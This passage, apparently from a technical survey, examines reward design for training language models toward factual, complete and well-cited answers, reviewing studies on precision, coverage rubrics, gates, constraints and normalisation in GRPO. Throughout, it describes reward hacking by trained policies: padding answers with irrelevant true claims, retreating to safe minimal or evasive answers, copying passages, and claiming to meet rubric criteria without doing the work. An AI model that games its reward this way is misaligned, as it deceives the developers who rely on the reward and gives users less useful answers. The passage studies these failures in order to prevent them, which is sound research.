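Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The logarithm makes each further fact worth less than the one before. "Win" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer before comparing the two.

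The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also changes which answers score best. "The lighthouse opened in 1871" now scores 1/2 on the first term, while the answer with four claims, three of them supported, scores 3/5 despite its false claim about the gallery. Adding four true sentences about the architect, the mayor, the contractor and the first keeper raises the longer answer's score to 7/9. The first term therefore discourages one-sentence answers but also encourages padding.

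In early experiments, Chen and colleagues saw the model give a detailed and precise answer that contained almost nothing about the person in the question. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model described him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

To measure the effect of each reward term, Chen and colleagues varied the terms' weights in training and tested the resulting models on six benchmarks. GPT-4o, a stronger judge than the one used in training, compared each answer with one from the original model.

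| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
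| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed here, which may be partly due to the 1 in the denominator, but it did make them less useful, judging by the win rate. Adding the detail term improved both precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, so the model that scored best on the two factual measures had the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in its answers that were true but less relevant.

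Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Increasing the detail weight then brought the win rate back down to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0$ for their main model, so the reward they recommend has no separate detail term.

The size of the detail effect is less certain than its direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward, and the version of GRPO used here doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the term stays small. Chen and colleagues give one result per setting, so part of the fall from 43.5% to 36.9% could be chance. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the incentive is ten times larger, and the model wrote about 50% more supported claims than it did without the term.

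Controlling answer length does not replace the relevance term. Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They picked pairs that differed in precision but were within 10% of each other in length. Precision reached 67.8% and the number of supported claims stayed above the original model's, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

With a weight of 0.1 on relevance, a model can also raise its reward by padding its answers. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, so its first term is 30/41, or 0.73. Adding 20 supported but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.82, a gain of 0.09, which is slightly less than the 0.1 the answer loses if the judge now prefers the original model's answer. Adding 30 gains 0.11, which outweighs that loss. If the answer would have lost the comparison anyway, padding does not reduce its relevance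 reward.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness when trying to reproduce the method. In biographies written by the trained model, the reward rose with the number of claims that were supported but irrelevant to the question, because the first term outweighed the relevance term. About 36% of the biographies contained at least one such claim. That doesn't show that training taught the model to pad its answers to earn more reward, since the figure was at the low end of the range for the tested methods that write long answers (36% to 46%).

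Amatya and colleagues didn't reproduce the published gains either. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But their run used a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added parameters, and the reward stayed flat throughout. They acknowledge that their results show what a tenth of the training achieves, but little about the full method.

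An obvious fix is to give credit only to claims that are both supported and relevant, which Amatya and colleagues suggest as future work. To audit the language model that filtered for relevance, two of them labelled 300 claims by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward built on this filter would deny credit to nearly as many relevant claims as irrelevant ones, and the policy could learn to leave out background that a reader needs.

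*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a preference reward and a detail reward as remedies for a model that had learned to give brief, evasive answers. The preference reward gave +1 when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. It barely changed the number of claims. The detail reward was the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original, capped at 1. It made the answers longer, but neither reward fully resolved the conflict with accuracy. The cap is useful because it removes the incentive to add claims once the new answer has as many as the original.

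### Discounting trivial and repeated claims

If padding inflates the count of supported claims, a developer can change which claims count. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) select the claims worth checking before passing them to the checker. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden can earn perfect precision by stating ten times that he is a human.

CORE first removes repetition. An NLI model tests every pair of claims, and if one entails the other, CORE can keep only one of them. Suppose an answer says that the Harwick lighthouse opened, that it opened in the nineteenth century and that it opened in 1871. Each later claim entails the earlier ones, so only one of the three can count.

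To decide which one, CORE gives each claim a weight. The developer lists some statements that are true of almost anything in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous" for biographies. A model then estimates how probable the claim is given each of these statements, and the weight is

$$w(c) = \min_{h} \, -\log p(c \mid h)$$

where $h$ runs over the list. A claim that follows from "this is a lighthouse" has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. The exact opening year is hard to guess, so it has a high weight. CORE selects the set of compatible claims with the largest total weight, drops claims that the obvious statements already entail, and computes precision on the rest. It also requires that most of the selected claims follow from the sentences they came from, because the program that splits an answer sometimes distorts it.

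The same selection also handles answers that hedge by listing several possibilities. If a model states that a coin landed both heads and tails, ordinary precision counts one true claim and one false claim, for a score of 50%. CORE keeps the combined claim, which is less probable than either part, and the answer scores 0.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned models to write biographies full of obvious facts or repetition. They scored the results with FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision.

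| Text | FActScore (%) | With CORE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal biographies | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2 | 0.7 |

Without CORE, GPT-2, a far weaker model, looks much more accurate than an ordinary Mistral model. In another test, Jiang and colleagues corrupted about half of the correct facts in a set of biographies and then appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted versions scored higher than the clean ones on FActScore, but never with CORE.

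Normal answers usually lose only a few points, but in medicine they fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Medical answers may contain more general statements that CORE treats as obvious but a patient would want to read.

These experiments did not test CORE under reinforcement learning. The models imitated padding that people had written as examples, whereas reinforcement learning would push a policy toward whatever CORE fails to penalize. CORE does not discourage short answers, because a single informative claim still earns 100%. The basic version would also count the facts about immigration law, since they were neither obvious nor repeated. Jiang and colleagues offer an extra relevance check for such cases, but this brings back the problem of judging relevance claim by claim.

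*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a related penalty during training, to sentences that add no new information to a small model's reasoning. A simpler version of the penalty built up quickly and punished long outputs too heavily. Its developers preferred a version that accumulates only on sentences that actually repeat earlier ones. A citation reward with the same flaw as the simpler version would push the policy back towards short answers.

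If a reward like DR Tulu's discounted obvious claims, the policy would no longer gain from adding lines such as "Lighthouses warn ships of rocks". The reward still wouldn't indicate which facts the user needed.

### Writing a checklist for each question

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rubric for each question, because the amount of detail a good answer needs depends on the question. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, independently list the points a full answer should contain. A third, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. Each point has a description, a label (required or optional) and, if the question comes with a document, supporting evidence. A point is required if either of the first two models marked it as required.

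Suppose that a rubric has $r_t$ required and $o_t$ optional points, and the answer covers $r_c$ and $o_c$ of them. The coverage score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & r_c < r_t \\[1.5ex] 0.8 & r_c = r_t,\ o_t = 0 \\[0.5ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & r_c = r_t,\ o_t > 0 \end{cases}$$

For the history of the Harwick lighthouse, the required points might be the opening year, the construction of the tower, the change to an electric lamp and the date the last keeper left. The architect and the storm damage might be optional. The answer with four claims covers three of the required points and scores 0.60. The single sentence about 1871 scores 0.20. Naming the architect raises the score only once the answer has covered all four required points, and naming the mayor never raises it.

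Wang and colleagues then compared five rewards. Let $G$ be 1 if the answer contains no unsupported or contradicted sentences, and 0 otherwise. Let $F$ be the number of supported sentences, and let $W$ be 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support only | $G$ |
| Support, detail and relevance | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1W$ |
| Support and coverage | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
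| Support, coverage and relevance | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W$ |
| Coverage only | $C$ |

The second reward loosely adapts the one by Chen and colleagues. It replaces the graded precision term with the all-or-nothing $G$, and it uses the heavy detail weight that lowered the win rate in the original ablation. We can therefore infer little from its results about the version that Chen and colleagues recommend.

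They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. Half came with documents and half were open questions from real users. The table shows averages over four benchmarks. "Supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "claims" is the number of factual sentences per answer.

| Reward | Qwen: supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: supported | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
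|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

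Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers in both models but lowered coverage. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage but lowered the share of fully supported answers, to fewer than one in ten on Qwen. The combined rewards improved both measures over the untrained models.

Most of the fall in Qwen's average coverage, from 0.459 to 0.334, can't be a specific effect of rewarding support. About 70% of it comes from one of the four benchmarks, which asks for biographies from memory. On that benchmark, Qwen's coverage fell from about 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including the one for coverage alone.

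In FACTS Grounding, the model answers from a supplied document, which is closer to the task that a citation reward scores. The figures below are averages of the two judge models' verdicts.

| Reward | Qwen: supported | Qwen: coverage | DeepSeek: supported | DeepSeek: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Support only | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
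| Support and coverage | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Coverage only | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

On this benchmark, rewarding support alone reduced coverage in both models, and Qwen's answers shrank from about nine factual sentences to fewer than five. Adding coverage to the reward gave DeepSeek much higher coverage than rewarding support alone, with no loss of support. The same change lowered Qwen's support by 20 points, though it stayed well above its starting point. The relevance term made little difference here, and the simpler sum of support and coverage seems just as good for a model that only answers from documents.

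Wang and colleagues prefer the sum of all three terms because of results on two other tests, creative writing and CL-bench, which scores answers with task-specific checklists. Rewarding support alone cut Qwen's win rate in creative writing from 0.208 to 0.108, while the sum raised it to 0.292. The sum was also the only reward that beat the untrained model on support and both other tests in both model families, which matters to developers whose models are also used for other tasks. However, CL-bench resembles the training reward, so a gain there is weaker evidence of general usefulness than a gain in creative writing.

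Wang and colleagues also claim that multiplying coverage by $G$ does worse on these outside tasks than adding the two, but neither their main table nor their appendix includes results for a multiplied reward.

Their sums penalise unsupported sentences more heavily than their word "soft" suggests. Support carries half the weight, so an answer with no unsupported sentences scores at least 0.5, and an answer with one scores at most 0.5. With all three terms, the single sentence about the lighthouse scores 0.58 even if it loses the comparison. The answer with four claims scores 0.34 even if it wins, because its sentence about the gallery is unsupported. Removing only that sentence raises the score to 0.84, and the reward is meant to teach the policy to do this. Coverage matters most when every attempt at a question contains an error, because it still ranks the attempts.

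A minimum length helps prevent answers that are too short to judge. In early runs that rewarded only support, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers below the minimum. All the results above include this penalty, but the model trained for support alone still cut its claims by more than half.

A further weakness of the coverage gains is that the same models wrote the training and test rubrics, and answers were judged with the same prompt in both. The policy clearly learned to satisfy rubrics of this kind on new questions, but Wang and colleagues report no human ratings to show whether readers would find the answers more complete.

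### Rewarding what the model already knows

Models other than the policy wrote these checklists, which may include facts that the policy doesn't know. A policy that answers from memory can only guess at those facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the checklist from the model's own answers. The method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question from the base model, splits them into claims and checks each claim against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist.

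During training, a checker marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. This gives two scores:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}} + N_{\text{missing}}}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}}}$$

The policy will also write claims that are not on the checklist. A truthfulness model, trained on the base model's verified and refuted claims, estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. The average of these estimates is a third score. Smaller terms reward format and general quality and penalise excessive length.

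Li and colleagues varied the weights of the three main scores on a 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives precision and recall on LongWiki, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and win rates against the base model on two other benchmarks.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | Precision | Recall | Win rate, LongFact (%) | Win rate, Factory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.435 | 0.661 | – | – |
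| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.679 | 0.434 | 49.2 | 22.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

When only truthfulness was rewarded, precision was highest, but recall and win rates fell sharply. Rewarding precision on the checklist did little to prevent this, because an answer can't contradict an item it omits. The recall term kept the answers thorough. The very high win rates partly reflect a weak baseline, a base model with only ten examples in its prompt.

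In a comparison that started from a fine-tuned model, rewarding both factual precision and the number of claims did nearly as well as KLCF. On LongWiki, recall was 0.472 with a reward for precision alone, 0.616 when the reward also counted claims, and 0.663 with KLCF, which had slightly better precision. On the hardest benchmark, counting claims gave a marginally higher combined score than KLCF. However, "recall" in these tests is the number of supported facts divided by a fixed target, such as 32. It measures detail rather than coverage of the question, so the tests can't show whether the checklist produced more relevant facts.

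KLCF has only been tried without documents. In grounded generation, a developer could sample several answers from the untrained policy with the documents in view, keep the claims that the documents support and reward the policy for including them. This would require few resources, and every item would be something the policy can find. But the reward would also leave out whatever the policy tends to miss. If none of the eight samples mentions the date the last keeper left, no later answer earns anything for including it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit for answers from memory and accept it deliberately, because they want the model to express what it knows, not learn new facts. A model that reads documents is supposed to report what it didn't know before, so a rubric written from the documents is a better fit.

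### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric rewards only the points its writers included. Wang and colleagues ran a pilot on 75 questions and found that rubrics written by two language models covered the content in answers from a varied set of models. That is a reasonable test of thoroughness, but the answers also came from language models, some from the same families as the rubric writers. The test would have missed any point that all of these models tend to omit. Asking a few specialists to list the important points before they see the rubric would be a harder test.

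Combining two writers' lists of required points reduces omissions but makes the rubric less focused. Since a point becomes required if either writer lists it, a rubric can have 20 required points worth 0.04 each, and the fact the user most wanted counts no more than a marginal one. The policy then scores well by mentioning everything briefly, which may partly explain why relevance declined in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. As in *AdvancedIF*, the policy in *OPD Before RL* (2026) could also earn credit by claiming to have met the criteria without giving the requested explanation.

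Contrary evidence is harder to reward. Suppose the Harwick lighthouse opened in 1871 according to passage A, but keepers first lit it in 1872 according to another retrieved passage, from the harbour log. The rubric lists 1871 as the opening year. An answer that reports both dates and explains the conflict is more useful than one that states 1871 as fact, but it earns nothing extra because both answers cover the point. Its additional sentence also adds a risk of losing the whole support term. Under KLCF it might score lower, because the checker could mark the second date as contradicting the checklist.

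A developer could give the rubric writers all the retrieved passages and tell them to add a required point wherever two passages disagree, such as "says that sources differ on the opening year". None of these studies has tried this. The rubric would only cover conflicts among passages the writers saw, and a policy that runs its own searches will find others. Rewarding these points could also train the policy to report disagreements that don't exist. The support check would have to compare both cited passages to reject a false sentence like "sources differ on the height of the tower".

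## Combining the terms into one reward

GRPO uses a single advantage for each answer, so a developer with separate scores for support, correctness and coverage has to combine them. The formula for combining them determines how much a gain in one score can make up for a loss in another, and how much harm one checker error does.

Suppose a user asks in what year the Harwick lighthouse lost its last keeper, and why. The policy writes four answers. Answer A is an honest attempt that gives the right year and most of the story, and 17 of its 20 claims have support. Answer B is one safe sentence about the lighthouse's opening in 1871. Answer C copies a retrieved passage that touches on some of the required points but not the year. Answer D gives the year and covers everything, but only three in ten of its claims have support.

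| Answer | Support | Correctness | Coverage | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Product | Gate on full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest and full | 0.85 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0 |
| B: one safe sentence | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C: copied passage | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D: complete, poorly supported | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0 |

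A gate withholds all or most of the reward unless one condition is met. The gate in the last column gives a reward equal to the average of correctness and coverage if every claim has support, and zero otherwise.

### Sums, products and gates

The weights in a sum determine how much of one term makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in coverage offsets a loss of 0.1 in support, which is why D comes close to A. Weighting support more heavily lowers D's total but raises those of the gamed answers, and A then leads C by only 0.02. If the checker then wrongly rejects one more of A's 20 claims, A's support drops to 0.80 and its total to 0.82, and the copied passage scores highest. With equal weights, the same error lowers A's total by less than 0.02 and leaves the order unchanged. An error about correctness has a larger effect because that term is all or nothing. With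 equal weights, it lowers A's total to 0.55, below D's but still above those of both gamed answers.

Under a product, a high score on one term can't make up for a zero on another, so B and C get a reward of 0. A single error can also remove the whole reward. If the checker fails to recognise the year in A, A's reward falls from 0.68 to 0. On a hard question where no attempt finds the year, every product is 0 and GRPO provides no learning signal. A sum would still rank the attempts, but it would rank C above B and so teach the policy to copy, which is arguably worse than no learning signal.

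The gate on full support works worst here because three weak claims reduce A's reward to zero, so the copied passage wins. The gate also penalizes long answers. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, an answer with twenty claims, all supported, fails about a third of the time. Lowering the requirement to 0.8 would let A pass with a reward of 0.90, but raising support above 0.8 would not increase the reward further.

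It helps more to change what the gate tests. B and C pass any test of support, but they fail a test of correctness. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend making the easier reward depend on the harder one:

$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Support is the easy term in this example because a policy can score well on it by saying little. If support counts only when the answer is correct, the equal-weight sum gives 0.88 for A, 0.03 for B, 0.13 for C and 0.77 for D. The developer can then safely weight support heavily. With a weight of 0.8 on support and 0.1 on each of the other two terms, the scores are 0.86, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.44, so A is far ahead of both the gamed answers and the poorly supported one. Ground-GRPO similarly rewards citations only in statements that contain the reference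 answer.

The design relies heavily on the correctness checker. If the checker wrongly accepts the copied passage, C jumps from 0.13 to 0.80 under equal weights. The checker also needs a reference answer. For open questions, a minimum level of coverage could replace the correctness check, although a coverage rubric is easier to satisfy superficially than a reference answer such as a date.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%,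 and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On an easier benchmark, accuracy stayed at 93.9%. This gate made the model prioritize correctness over length, which moderate changes in weight had not done. The result is relevant to citation checks because a policy can easily satisfy either a length limit or a citation check by writing less.

### Setting minimums instead of weights

Developers often know what level of support they need but not what weight would produce it. They can then maximise one term and set minimums for the others, for example:

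$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{support}] \ge 0.8,\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{correctness}] \ge 0.9$$

The averages are over all the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. In practice, the algorithm still trains on a weighted sum, but the weights change during training. The weight on support (a Lagrange multiplier) rises while average support is below 0.8 and falls while it is above.

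A policy that always writes answers like A meets both minimums. Always writing B or C fails on correctness, and always writing D fails on support. But a policy can give up any margin above a minimum to improve another term. If it wrote D once in every eleven answers and A the rest of the time, average support would be exactly 0.80 and coverage would rise from 0.80 to 0.82, though the D answers would be mostly unsupported. Limiting the share of answers with low support prevents this better than setting a minimum on average support.

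A consistent bias in the checker matters much more than a single error, which has little effect on the average. If the checker rejects 10% of good claims, even flawless full answers average 0.90 and cannot meet a minimum of 0.95. The weight on support would then keep rising until the policy was training on little else.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the approach in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a dialogue, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They set targets for the rewards near these turning points and let the weights adjust so that the policy reached the targets without exceeding them, while staying close to the original model. This beat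 fixed weights when each method had ten tuning runs. Setting the targets 10% too low or too high gave worse results.

The evaluation score was an average of other automatic text measures, not human judgment, and Moskovitz and colleagues needed it to find the turning points. Still, the experiment suggests that support may need a ceiling as well as a minimum. Beyond some level, a model can raise support more easily by deleting claims than by finding better sources. If the lopsided sum in the table stopped counting support above 0.85, A would keep its 0.86, while B would drop to 0.69 and C to 0.72. The closest variant they tried maximised both rewards but held each below a limit. It did worse than exact targets, which they attribute to unstable optimisation. A fixed ceiling has no moving weights, so it may avoid that problem, but they didn't test one.

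Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) added minimums to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* and compared them with sums and a gate. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's overall score multiplies an average of progress, comfort and similar terms by safety conditions that each score 0 or 1, so one violation brings the score to 0. The version with minimums required the model to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in at least 99% of cases. The sums and minimums in the table normalise each term separately.

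| Training reward | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| The overall score itself (a gate) | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Sum, weights tuned by hand | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Minimums | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Under the equal-weight sum, the car got further along its route but left the drivable area more often. Training directly on the overall score lowered it. Girgis and colleagues explain that any violation reduces the reward to zero, so the model gets no credit for partial improvement. With minimums, the model made less progress and became much safer, though it still fell short of 99%.

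The table has one result per method, and a driving benchmark with several hard conditions differs greatly from a citation reward. A second experiment, by Girgis and colleagues, is closer to the problem of short answers. It used school mathematics, rewarded brevity, and set minimums for correctness and format. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a sum of separately normalised rewards cut solutions to an average of 127 tokens, and 76.8% were correct. With minimums, solutions averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct. Other weights might have narrowed that gap.

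For questions with reference answers, rewarding citation support only when the answer is correct is probably the best starting point, because it is simple and removes the easiest ways to game the score. Setting a minimum support score makes more sense when the developer has measured how honest answers score on the checker in use. Without that measurement, the developer has to guess the minimum, just as they would have to guess a weight.

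### Putting the terms on one scale

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same question, so a term that is equal for every attempt cancels out. If all four attempts give the right year, the correctness term has no effect on that question, whatever its weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed training questions that their model always or never answered correctly.

When the terms vary, the one that varies most has the most influence on the sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias towards high-variance rewards as an opening for reward hacking and proposes rescaling each reward by its variance. Among the four lighthouse answers, the standard deviation is 0.50 for correctness, 0.35 for coverage and 0.29 for support, so correctness has the most influence when the weights are equal.

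Summing first also prevents plain GRPO from distinguishing two answers with equal totals, whatever mix of rewards produced them. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, includes a proof of this. The behavior is a fault only if the developer didn't intend a high score on one reward to make up for a low score on another. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) notes that summing first is correct if the weights are meant to apply to the raw scores.

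The alternative is to normalise each term within the group and then add the results. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this in *LongWriter-Zero* to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write very long texts. They averaged separate advantages for length, writing quality and format so that length or format would not overwhelm quality. Writing scores rose steadily during training, but that alone doesn't show what the normalisation contributed. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the same approach for a model that searches documents. AWA-RL also normalises each term before applying its weights of 3 for citation coverage, 2 for the outcome and 1 for the redundancy penalty.

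Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small penalty, just as it magnified the refusal reward of 0.05. Suppose that 16 attempts have the same citation coverage, half are correct, and one correct attempt gets the mildest redundancy penalty, 0.25, while the others get none. After normalisation, that attempt loses 4.13 points relative to the others, but a correct outcome is worth only 4.00 points more than a wrong one. The correct answer with a slightly redundant citation therefore ranks below the wrong answers, even though redundancy has half the weight of the outcome. The same would happen if the checker had applied the penalty by mistake.

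Support scores have the same problem because they vary continuously. Take four correct answers with support of 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94 and coverage of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Under a plain sum with equal weights, the last answer clearly has the highest reward. If each term is normalised separately, the two cancel exactly and all four answers get an advantage of 0. A difference of 0.02 in support, which could come from one wrong verdict in fifty, cancels a difference of 0.4 in coverage.

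Olaleye and colleagues derive the general rule that separate normalisation divides each term's weight by the term's standard deviation on each question. They note that this matters mainly for continuous rewards. With four attempts, a pass-or-fail reward that varies at all has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58, so its weight barely changes from question to question. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) likewise objects that separate normalisation still weights the terms implicitly.

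Separate normalisation nevertheless tended to do better in the experiments. In the driving study, it beat summing first with equal weights (0.490 against 0.445), tuned weights (0.623 against 0.463) and minimums (0.774 against 0.743). Liu and colleagues found gains of about two percentage points in tool-calling accuracy, averaged over five runs, though results on mathematics with the larger models were mixed. Many of these rewards were pass-or-fail. For a continuous support score, a developer could keep the benefit and limit the noise by setting a floor on the standard deviation. With a floor of 0.1, the support scores above would give advantages between −0.1 and +0.1, and coverage would determine the ranking.

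Another option is to compute the standard deviation over the whole batch of questions, where it is rarely close to 0. In three runs with two rewards, Olaleye and colleagues found weak evidence that this lowers the training reward compared with normalising per question.

Correlated terms cause a separate distortion, because the sum counts what they share more than once. Suppose citation recall, citation precision and coverage each have weight 1 and variance 1, and recall and precision have a correlation of 0.8, while neither is correlated with coverage. Recall and precision then each have a covariance of 1.8 with the total, compared with 1 for coverage. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by whitening the terms, which removes their correlations, before adding them. With three or four rewards, whitening raised the average training reward by almost 4% over Liu and colleagues' method,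 but accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower.

Whitening can reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted $a > b$, the one with the smaller weight ends up with a negative weight if their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. In a mathematics run with weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the correlation was about 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.55, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Merging near-duplicate terms is simpler and safer, for example by using citation F1 instead of separate terms for recall and precision.

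### Testing the reward before training

A developer can find many of these faults without training a model. For each of a few dozen questions, someone writes an honest answer and several gamed ones: a safe sentence, a refusal, a copied passage, a padded answer, an answer with surplus citations, and a complete but unsupported answer. The checkers used in training then score them all, and the honest answer should score highest. Some of the honest answers should be mediocre, because the policy's early attempts will be mediocre too.

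For a weighted sum, this test gives a range of acceptable weights. If support has $k$ times the weight of correctness and of coverage, answer A beats C, the copied passage, when $0.15k < 1.4$, or $k < 9.3$. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 ($k = 8$) barely pass. If A's support were only 0.60, it would beat C only if $k < 3.5$ and D only if $k > 0.67$, so any $k$ between 0.7 and 3.4 ranks even this weaker honest answer first.

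The test must include the normalisation step, since normalising can change the order. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the plain sum ranks A first. But if the four answers form a group and the developer normalises each term separately, C gets an advantage of 0.44, B 0.35 and A 0.34. Support already has a heavy weight, and dividing by its standard deviation, the smallest of the three, increases its influence further. With equal weights, A stays first after normalisation, with an advantage of 0.62.

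The next step is to compare weights that differ by a factor of four or more in short training runs, since Liu and colleagues saw little change from smaller steps. Chen and colleagues' comparison of weights for detail and relevance is a good model for judging the results because it used outside measures rather than the reward. Repeating each setting with different random seeds shows which differences are larger than chance would explain.

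These runs can rule out bad weights, but they can't prove that the others are safe. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs with plain GRPO, correctness began to decline only after about 400 steps. The empty-template trick in *Debate as Reward* took six epochs to appear. A short run can also make a good setup look bad. With separate normalisation, correctness fell at first while the model learned to meet the length limit, then recovered and kept improving.

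The developer should log each term's raw score throughout training, because the total can rise while one term falls, and normalised scores average zero by design. The standard deviation within groups shows where noise is being amplified, and the correlations between terms show which ones have become near-duplicates. The developer should also log answer length, the number of claims and the refusal rate, even if they aren't part of the reward. Liu and colleagues also tracked the longest response in each batch. Under plain GRPO, its length began to rise sharply after about 400 steps, while the average score on the length reward still looked almost perfect.

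## Choosing the checkers that give the reward during training

Weights, gates and minimums all depend on checkers' verdicts, so a developer has to choose which checkers to use. A checker can err by accepting unsupported text or by rejecting supported text, and a policy can exploit only the first kind of error. The obvious method of picking the checker that is most accurate on human-labelled answers doesn't separate the two.

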